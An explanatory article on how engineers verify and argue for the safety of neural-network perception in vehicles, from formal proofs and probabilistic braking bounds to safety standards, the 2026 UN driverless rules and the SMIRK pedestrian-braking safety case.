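Researchers wanted to prove that a network developed by Audi, which read camera images and produced the next point for the car to steer towards, would never steer far to the left when the road bent to the right. They could not define "bends to the right" in pixels, so they trained a small second network to recognise it from the numbers in one of the main network's last layers. The verification tool then only had to analyse those last layers. It searched for values for which the second network detected a right-hand bend while the main network steered far left.

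The tool also needed limits on the values in that layer. Cheng and colleagues used the ranges they observed on training images from a stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany. The proof holds only while the values stay within those ranges, so the car has to monitor them as it drives.

On these terms, they proved that the network would not steer far left on a right-hand bend, but they could not prove that it would not steer straight ahead. For other conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the second network did little better than chance, probably because the last layers no longer held that information.

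The proof also leaves out any right-hand bend that the second network fails to recognise. The same gap would be serious in a proof about pedestrians, because a second network that used the detector's own last layers to recognise them would probably miss many of the people the detector misses, and those are the most important cases to cover.

In another approach from the 2026 competition, one network takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and generates an image of a vehicle at that distance ahead. A second network estimates the distance from the image. An engineer can then define a set of images by choosing a range for each of these five inputs, and check whether the estimate always stays close to the true distance. The two best tools found eight proofs and 12 counterexamples in 21 problems. But the images are at most 64 × 64 pixels, and a proof covers only vehicles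 that the first network can draw.

### Replacing the detector with measured probabilities

Engineers can also measure how often the network errs, and then prove how those errors affect the whole vehicle. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. When the aircraft was pointing roughly straight ahead, the network recognised this in 4,748 of 7,035 images, or 67.5%. The researchers modelled the aircraft and its controller, using frequencies like this one in place of the camera and network. A probabilistic model checker, a program that works through every possible course of events in a model, then calculated the chance of the aircraft leaving the taxiway.

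A measured frequency can differ from the true probability, so a result that relies on it may be too optimistic. Cleaveland and colleagues developed a method for emergency braking that accounts for this difference.

They first divide the distance to the obstacle into bins. In the example, ten 5 m bins cover the 50 m. They then count how often the network detects the obstacle in each bin. In their simulated test, the detector produced about 360 outputs per approach from 210 m, so 500 approaches would put roughly 4,300 outputs in each 5 m bin. Suppose 2,924 of the outputs between 25 and 30 m, or 68%, are detections.

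The next step is to compute a confidence interval for each bin. The final result needs 95% confidence, so the allowed 5% chance of error is divided equally among the ten bins, and each interval needs 99.5% confidence. For this bin, the interval runs from 66% to 70%.

That interval covers only the average over the bin, and the network probably detects the lorry more often at 25 m than at 30 m. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore fit a smooth curve to all the data and widen the interval at both ends by the amount the curve changes across the bin. In one of their tests, the chance of detection at *x* metres followed the curve

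*P*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>0.1(*x* − 35)</sup>)

This falls from 73% at 25 m to 62% at 30 m. The difference is 11 percentage points, so the interval widens to 55% to 81%. Without the widening, the interval would have left out the true values at both ends of the bin.

The width of the bins matters, as the same curve and the same number of approaches show:

| Bin width | Outputs per bin | Uncertainty from counting | Widening | Total, each way |
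|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 86 | 19 points | 0 points | 19 points |
| 1 m | 860 | 5 points | 2 points | 7 points |
| 5 m | 4,300 | 2 points | 11 points | 13 points |
| 10 m | 8,600 | 1 point | 20 points | 21 points |

Narrow bins make the model larger and slower to check, and very narrow ones contain too little data. The detection rate varies too much within wide bins.

Finally, the researchers combine the intervals with a model of the car and its two-threshold braking rule. At each step, the network detects the obstacle or misses it, the rule chooses how hard to brake, and the car moves to a new distance and speed. The model checker finds the highest and lowest probability of a collision that the intervals allow.

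A small case shows how this works. Suppose the car stops in time only if the network detects the lorry in at least two of the next three steps, all within the same bin. If the chance of detection is *p* in each step, the chance of a collision is

(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)²

This gives a chance of collision between 9%, when *p* is 0.81, and 43%, when *p* is 0.55. Using the measured 68% alone would have given 24%, with no indication of how far off that figure might be.

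### Testing the bounds in simulation

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method in the CARLA simulator. They collected 181,000 detector outputs from 500 approaches at a constant 6 m/s and used them to calculate the bounds. They then compared the bounds with their 500 braking runs at 20 m/s, 330 of which ended in a collision. That is 66%, with a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 70%. They repeated the calculation with different bin widths and compared their method with three simpler ones:

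| Method | Did the bounds contain the measured result? |
|---|---|
| Full method | at every bin width |
| Confidence intervals without widening | only with narrow bins |
| Smooth curve and its own confidence interval | not with narrow bins |
| Frequencies without confidence intervals, an earlier method | never |

The results support the full method, but only for one detector and one starting position. They also show that a valid bound doesn't mean the car is safe, since the bound here was correct for a system that crashed in two runs out of three.

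### What the bounds assume

The test used one camera and one stationary obstacle, a red Toyota Prius. The collision bounds would not apply to a dark trailer or a real camera without new data. The detection rates also came from approaches much slower than the braking runs. On a real car, hard braking tips the nose down and shifts the camera's view, which could change the detection rate at a given distance.

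The controller has no memory. To include a rule that waits for several detections, an engineer would have to add the last few results to the model's state, which makes the model larger.

The proof also assumes that the true detection rate varies no more within a bin than the smooth curve does. Cleaveland and colleagues say this assumption largely held in their tests. It could fail if, for example, a reflection hid the lorry only between 27 and 28 m, because a curve fitted to all distances would smooth out the dip in detection rate.

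The most doubtful assumption for real roads is that the chance of detection depends only on the modelled state, here the distance. Suppose the network detects the lorry in 90% of frames at every distance, and the car crashes only if the network misses it ten times in a row. If the misses are independent, this happens once in ten billion approaches. But suppose instead that low sun hides the lorry throughout one approach in ten, and the network never misses it otherwise. The detection rate is still 90% at every distance, so the model still predicts one crash in ten billion approaches, although the car crashes in one approach in ten.

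Collecting more data of the same kind would only narrow the intervals around 90%. The intervals may also be too narrow already, because the method treats each output as independent. An approach at 6 m/s contributes eight or nine outputs to a 5 m bin in less than a second. If those eight or nine were always identical, the 4,300 outputs would amount to only 500 independent ones, and the confidence interval should be about three times as wide.

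### A separate model for each condition

One remedy is to measure detection separately for each lasting condition. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, did this for the Boeing taxiing system, whose network estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones.

They built one model for bright light and one for darkness, and calculated the chance that the aircraft would stray more than 8 m from the centre line or turn more than 35° away from it. The table gives the highest chance over two successive periods of 20 steps each, for an aircraft that very probably starts in the right position:

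| Light in the two periods | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| one model for all images | 30.7% |

The single model treats the light as changing at random from one step to the next. It overstates the danger tenfold in steady bright light and understates it by almost half in steady darkness. In the example with low sun, separate models would show that the car never crashes in ordinary light and always crashes in low sun. Since low sun affects one approach in ten, the engineer would correctly calculate that the car crashes on one approach in ten overall.

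Watson and colleagues also derived a rule for conditions that change in an unknown order. Suppose that the chance of failure in any one period is at most *ε* for an aircraft that starts within certain limits, and that an aircraft that has not failed is still within those limits at the end. The chance of failure over *k* periods is then at most

1 − (1 − *ε*)<sup>*k*</sup>

For the taxiing system in any mixture of light and dark, they could prove this with *ε* = 0.306. After only five periods the bound is 84%, which is correct but too high to be useful. An emergency stop lasts only a few seconds, so the light and weather will usually stay the same throughout, except in places such as a tunnel mouth. The separate models are therefore more useful for braking than the rule for combining them.

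The method can separate only the conditions that someone has thought of, and each combination of them needs its own data. Five light levels, four kinds of weather and three kinds of obstacle make 60 combinations, which require 30,000 approaches at 500 each. Misses within one combination can still be related, for instance if the network consistently overlooks one colour of trailer.

### Extending the method to several sensors

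None of these experiments combined several kinds of sensor, but Cleaveland and colleagues' method could in principle handle a fusion network. The method uses only the detector's outputs, so an engineer could record all the sensors during the same approaches to an obstacle and count how often the fusion network detects it.

Cleaveland and colleagues note that their method can handle any fixed, finite list of outputs. For a car with separate camera and radar detectors, the engineer would count four outcomes in each bin: both detect the obstacle, only the camera does, only the radar does, or neither does. These counts would include misses that both sensors make in the same frame, but not the effect of a condition that blinds both for a whole approach.

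Showing that joint misses are rare would again take a lot of data. Even if the two detectors never missed the obstacle at the same time in 4,300 outputs, the 99.5% confidence interval for the joint miss rate would extend to about 0.14% per frame, before any widening.

A proof can include the network itself if the sensor's errors are modelled. In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) did this for a one-tenth-scale racing car that steers by lidar. Shiny surfaces deflect some of the laser beams, so the lidar registers open space where there is a wall. They used real scans to learn which beams this would affect and added the errors to an ideal model of the lidar. They then proved that, with a network correcting the scans, the car could drive safely despite these errors. To keep the calculation manageable, they used only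 21 of the 1,081 beams in a typical scan.

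## Assembling the evidence into a safety case

The proof for the racing car covers one kind of lidar error and 21 beams. Track tests, crash statistics and searches in simulation have other limits, so a developer needs to show how the results fit together. The developer does this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

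The argument starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones that evidence can support. For the example car, the main claim might be that AEB stops the car before it hits a stationary vehicle on a dry road at up to 20 m/s. This depends on at least two narrower claims. The first is that the car can brake to a stop within 25 m. The second is that the network detects the vehicle while it is still at least 37 m away, the distance the car needs to react and brake. Brake tests can support the first claim and recordings the second. If the recordings contain no dark trailers, an assessor can see that the detection claim is the weak part of the argument.

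### What each standard covers

Suppose the car fails to brake for the lorry. If a memory fault corrupted one of the network's trained values, that is a malfunction, which ISO 26262 covers. If every part worked as designed but the network has trouble detecting dark trailers, the hazard falls under ISO 21448. The network may have this trouble because its training data contained too few dark trailers, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers how developers should specify and check such data. UL 4600 covers the safety case itself and what its authors have to consider.

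| Document | Question | Edition |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Can a hardware or software fault cause harm? | second, 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Can the system cause harm when nothing is broken? | first, 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Has the developer controlled the risks that come with AI? | first, December 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Is the safety case complete and sound? | third, 2023 |

None of the four is a law. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is still a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue more quickly than a full international standard. It applies to AI in safety-related systems of series-production vehicles other than mopeds. ISO listed it for revision in February 2026.

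ISO 26262 takes the intended function as given. Werling and colleagues point out that if the specification of an automated car does not mention potholes, engineers who follow the standard will not derive any safety requirement for them. The standard also expects engineers to correct every error they find, which suits ordinary code but not a learned detector. Werling and colleagues give the example of a detector required to find every pedestrian within 50 m and locate each one to within 1 m. Engineers can improve the network's results, but thorough testing will always turn up cases that violate the requirement.

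ISO 21448 covers such errors. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger them, change the system where necessary, and test it in known hazardous situations. They also have to search for unknown ones and keep monitoring the system after its release. According to Betschinske and colleagues, engineers can set a hazard aside if people can generally control it or if it causes no harm. A rear-end collision after a false activation meets neither condition, so an AEB developer can't set that hazard aside.

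ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for trained components on safety requirements, data quality, system design, testing and the evidence for a safety case. But it starts from a performance target already assigned to the network. Werling and colleagues object that, for cars whose driver may look away, the ISO documents do not adequately explain how to derive that target from an acceptable risk for the whole car.

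The gap matters less when a driver is supervising. In the paper's lane-keeping example, a simple limit on steering force prevents any sudden swerve that the driver could not correct. The network's remaining errors are mild, so a rate of one failure in 1,000 hours may be acceptable. A developer can support that rate at 95% confidence with about 3,000 failure-free hours on the road.

UL 4600 is a US standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it does not directly address AEB in an ordinary car. It requires an independent assessment and a safety case that addresses a list of topics and common mistakes. It does not set a minimum detection rate.

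### Which rules required a safety case in 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions because countries approve vehicles differently. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each model before sale. A parallel Global Technical Regulation also serves countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Both make a safety case part of the manufacturer's evidence.

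Neither version bound manufacturers immediately. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object to Regulation 185, so it cannot take effect before late January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that entry into force was expected in about a month, which cannot be right for this regulation. The Global Technical Regulation binds manufacturers only once a country has written it into national law.

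The European Union already had a similar requirement. Its approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, require performance tests and what is in substance a safety case: documents in which the manufacturer demonstrates that the system poses no unreasonable safety risk. An outline that the US regulator NHTSA submitted to the UN working group in October 2026 lists "Safety Case" as a potential chapter, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

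All these rules concern automated driving. For AEB in a car with a driver, regulators still rely mainly on track tests.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that Japan's representative told the forum the UN rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria. This suits a learned system, since no short list of tests can cover everything it may encounter. But it also requires authorities to judge an argument, which is harder than checking test results.

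### SMIRK, a safety case anyone can read

Companies rarely publish their safety cases in full. An exception is SMIRK, a simulator-only pedestrian AEB system for a car with a driver. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes how a Swedish group of researchers and companies built it and released the code, the images and the complete safety case for its learned part.

SMIRK's radar detects objects on a collision course. When the time to collision falls below 4 s, a neural network called YOLOv5 uses the camera image to check whether the object is a pedestrian. A second network rejects anything that differs too much from the training images, and hand-written rules discard impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the object passes every check, the car brakes at full force.

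This combines sensors much more simply than a fusion network does, and an engineer can see which step stopped the car from braking. However, if the radar misses a pedestrian, the camera network never checks for one. The safety case covers the camera network and its filter but not the radar.

The group followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building a safety case for a learned component. Engineers define the component's role, set its safety requirements, specify and check the data, train the network, verify it on separate data, and test it in the complete system. At each stage they write down an argument and the evidence for it.

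### From a hazard to a percentage

SMIRK's main requirement is to brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, which rules out both missed pedestrians and false activations.

The group rated the severity of a missed pedestrian as very high, but noted that the driver can still brake. A false activation can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. SMIRK's limits are consistent with this difference, as they allow the network to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 m but to produce false detections in no more than 0.1% of images.

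The group adapted most of these limits from earlier work on pedestrian detection rather than calculating them from an acceptable number of injuries. The main limit, 93% accuracy within 80 m, comes from a worked example in the AMLAS guide, and the group then checked that it was workable for SMIRK. The 80 m distance suits SMIRK because at its top speed of 70 km/h, an object 4 s away is 78 m ahead.

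The group then wrote 20 requirements for the data. To support the 93% figure, the images had to show pedestrians from 10 to 100 m away, from every angle, standing still or moving at up to 15 km/h, and sometimes partly hidden. To support the 7% limit, they had to include every type of pedestrian that SMIRK was meant to encounter.

The simulator offered eight suitable human figures, and the group recorded each in 616 scenarios. The group trained the network on three figures, all adults, and used two more for tests during development. It kept the remaining three, a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker, for the final test, so a network that had memorised the training figures would do badly on it. Engineers who had not worked on the network ran the final test.

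### What the tests found

The table shows the results of the final test, with and without the filter for unfamiliar images:

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

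The percentages in the top row look low compared with the miss rates because the group divided by the total number of images, including those without a pedestrian. Of the pedestrians within 80 m, the network detected about 99.9% on its own and 98% with the filter.

Without the filter, the network produced twice as many false detections as the limit allows. The filter brought them within the limit but made misses within 50 m about 18 times as frequent.

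The bottom row has two limits because the paper is inconsistent. The written requirement allows two or more misses in 1% of five-image sequences, but Borg and colleagues compare the results with a limit of 3%. The complete component's rate is 2.3%, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. They conclude that the component meets every requirement and do not explain why the limits differ.

Over all distances, the filter added 2,762 misses, and 2,546 of them involved the road worker. The paper's tables list this figure only under "males", but the road worker was the only man in the final test. The filter had been trained on three adults in ordinary clothes, so his work clothes probably differed too much from its training data. The paper's log of known errors includes distant children and partly hidden pedestrians, but not this problem. IIHS similarly found that some systems in real cars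 had more trouble detecting a mannequin with reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing.

The group then tested the whole system. The test parameters allowed 2,430 combinations of pedestrian, position, direction and speed, and the group chose 25 that together covered every pair of values. It added 13 scenarios with cubes, cones and other simple shapes, then repeated all 38 with small random changes. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian, including the road worker, and did not brake for any of the shapes.

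Two of the 25 original pedestrian scenarios still ended in a collision. In one, a pedestrian stood or walked 15 m ahead of a car travelling at 11 m/s, which slowed to 3.1 m/s before impact. In the other, a pedestrian 20 m away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which hit the pedestrian at 15.99 m/s.

The second result is puzzling because the car barely slowed, although the paper reports that SMIRK braked as soon as the radar triggered it. If the brakes had taken 0.25 s to act and then slowed the car at 8 m/s², it would have hit the pedestrian at about 8 m/s. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, so an assessor would want to see the log of that run.

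Even braking in all 50 runs with pedestrians would be only modest evidence that SMIRK is reliable. If those runs were a random sample of real encounters, the result would show with 95% confidence only that SMIRK fails to brake in fewer than about 6% of real encounters. The runs were not a random sample, so the 6% figure is not a measured limit on SMIRK's real failure rate.

### When a 7% miss rate is tolerable

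Missing 7% of pedestrians sounds unacceptable, but the limit applies to single images. SMIRK processes ten images a second, so at 20 m/s one missed image delays braking by 2 m. In the example with the obstacle at 50 m, the car has 0.66 to 0.79 s to spare, enough for about six images. If misses are independent, the chance that the network misses the pedestrian in all six is

0.07⁶ ≈ 0.0000001

or about one in 8.5 million.

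But misses can also last for a whole approach, as in the low-sun example. If the 7% are all people in one kind of coat, whom the network never detects, the car fails to brake for one pedestrian in 14.

SMIRK's requirement for five-image sequences is meant to help. A network that misses pedestrians in 7% of images, independently from one image to the next, would fail it because about 4% of its sequences would contain two or more misses. But a network that misses one pedestrian in a hundred in every image could pass, because only 1% of its sequences would contain misses. An assessor therefore also needs to know in how many approaches the network never makes a usable detection.

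SMIRK's misses are far from independent. With the filter, it missed about 1.9% of pedestrians within 80 m. If those misses were spread at random, about 0.35% of five-image sequences would contain two or more, but in the test, 2.3% did.

The design makes this worse because once the filter has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps rejecting it whatever later images show. If the filter rejects the road worker in the first image, nine perfect detections over the next second will not start the brakes. The group chose this rule because its scenarios never contain more than one object, and it relied on the driver to brake if the filter was wrong, but a driverless car has no one to do that.

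### What the group learned

AMLAS requires 34 items of evidence and argument. The group needed all of them for one network that detects a single pedestrian on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic. Rain, darkness, cyclists or a second pedestrian would each require new data and tests, and the rule about rejected objects would also have to change.

Simulation made it easy to create images of pedestrians, but it produced poor examples of everything else. On a real road, a camera records thousands of bins, bushes and signs, whereas a simulator contains only the objects someone adds. The group had to include cylinders in the training images before the network could reliably tell simple shapes from pedestrians. SMIRK's perfect record against cubes and cones is therefore weak evidence of how often it would brake for a bin.

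The radar tests have a similar weakness. Borg and colleagues gave every pedestrian the same radar signature and every shape a simple spherical signature. They acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results.

They also found value judgements in a formula that looks purely technical. Training produces many versions of a network, and a score decides which one to keep. YOLOv5's standard score is

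0.1 × *A* + 0.9 × *B*

*A* measures how well the network finds objects when a predicted box only has to overlap the true one by half. *B* averages the same measure over stricter overlaps, so tighter boxes score higher. If one version scores 0.99 on *A* and 0.70 on *B*, and another scores 0.96 and 0.78, the formula gives them 0.729 and 0.798. It therefore selects the second, which is worse at finding pedestrians but draws tighter boxes. That is probably the wrong choice for an emergency brake. The group used *A* alone, partly because assessors can understand it more easily.

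Neither score gives extra weight to children. A developer who added such a weight would have to decide how many missed adults are as bad as one missed child. The group made a comparable choice about its images. It roughly matched the age and sex of the pedestrians in them to those of pedestrians killed in Sweden, then raised the share of women from 31% to 37.5% to reduce possible bias.

### Objections to safety cases

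People who write a safety case set out to show that a system is safe, so they may notice supporting evidence more readily than contrary evidence. This happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed serious fire hazards, partly because people assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

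Supporters reply that a good process makes people look for problems. AMLAS requires a log of erroneous behaviour, and a company can ask a separate team to argue that the system is unsafe. SMIRK shows that a log is not enough, because the road worker is missing from its log. But the group published its results in detail, so other people can find the omission.

A safety case can also rest on thresholds that nobody has justified. SMIRK's limit of 0.1% false detections per image sounds strict, but its meaning depends on how often the radar triggers the camera network. Betschinske and colleagues describe how ISO 21448 links an acceptable rate of harm to a permitted rate of false activations:

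permitted rate = acceptable rate of harm / (*E* × *C* × *S*)

*E* is the chance that a false activation happens where it could cause harm, *C* is the chance that nobody can prevent a collision, and *S* is the chance that the collision is severe enough to count. Suppose society accepts one injury per 100 million km, a car is following closely in half of all false activations, its driver cannot stop in a fifth of those cases, and a tenth of the resulting collisions injure someone. The product of the three chances is 0.01, so AEB may brake falsely at most once per million km.

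If the radar triggers the camera network for a harmless object every 10 km, and the network checks one image each time, a false-detection rate of 0.1% leads to one false activation every 10,000 km, which is 100 times the permitted rate. These numbers are all invented, but a real safety case needs a measured value for each. Without those values, passing the 0.1% test does not show that the car is safe. The best reason to write down a provisional threshold is that critics can then challenge it.

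A more basic difficulty is that the developer usually collects the data, writes the labels and chooses the tests, so anything missing from the labels is also missing from the whole safety case.

Independent checks can reduce this dependence. An assessor could choose 300 labelled objects at random and check their labels against the original recordings. If all 300 are correct, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all labels are wrong. This would not reveal objects that have no label, so the assessor would also have to search random images for unlabelled objects. For situations that the developer never recorded, the assessor needs new tests or data from cars in service.

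### What an independent assessor can see

For the electronics of an AEB system, UN Regulation 152 requires only a review of documents. The new UN rules for automated driving require more: manufacturers must undergo an audit of their safety management, show that their simulators are credible, record safety-relevant data in the car and report on performance after launch. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's interpretation of the draft, says authorities may also demand demonstrations, audits or extra tests to support the manufacturer's claims.

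These powers help only if the authority has people who can use them. An assessor who reads a summary of SMIRK sees that the component met its requirements. One who compares the written limits with the results finds the discrepancy between 1% and 3%. Finding the problem with the road worker also requires combining the table of results with the list of figures in the final test.

Concerns about liability can restrict access to information even in an open project. Borg and colleagues report that the companies were very reluctant to be named in any way that might suggest legal responsibility, so the group removed most records of which partner had contributed what. An outsider can examine the code and the images, but may not be able to find out who made a decision and ask them why.

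With the published files, an assessor could still do much more than review documents. They could run the filter on the images from the road worker's 616 scenarios and count how often it rejects him. The car stands still in those scenarios, so measuring how often the filter prevents braking would require new simulator runs with a moving car.
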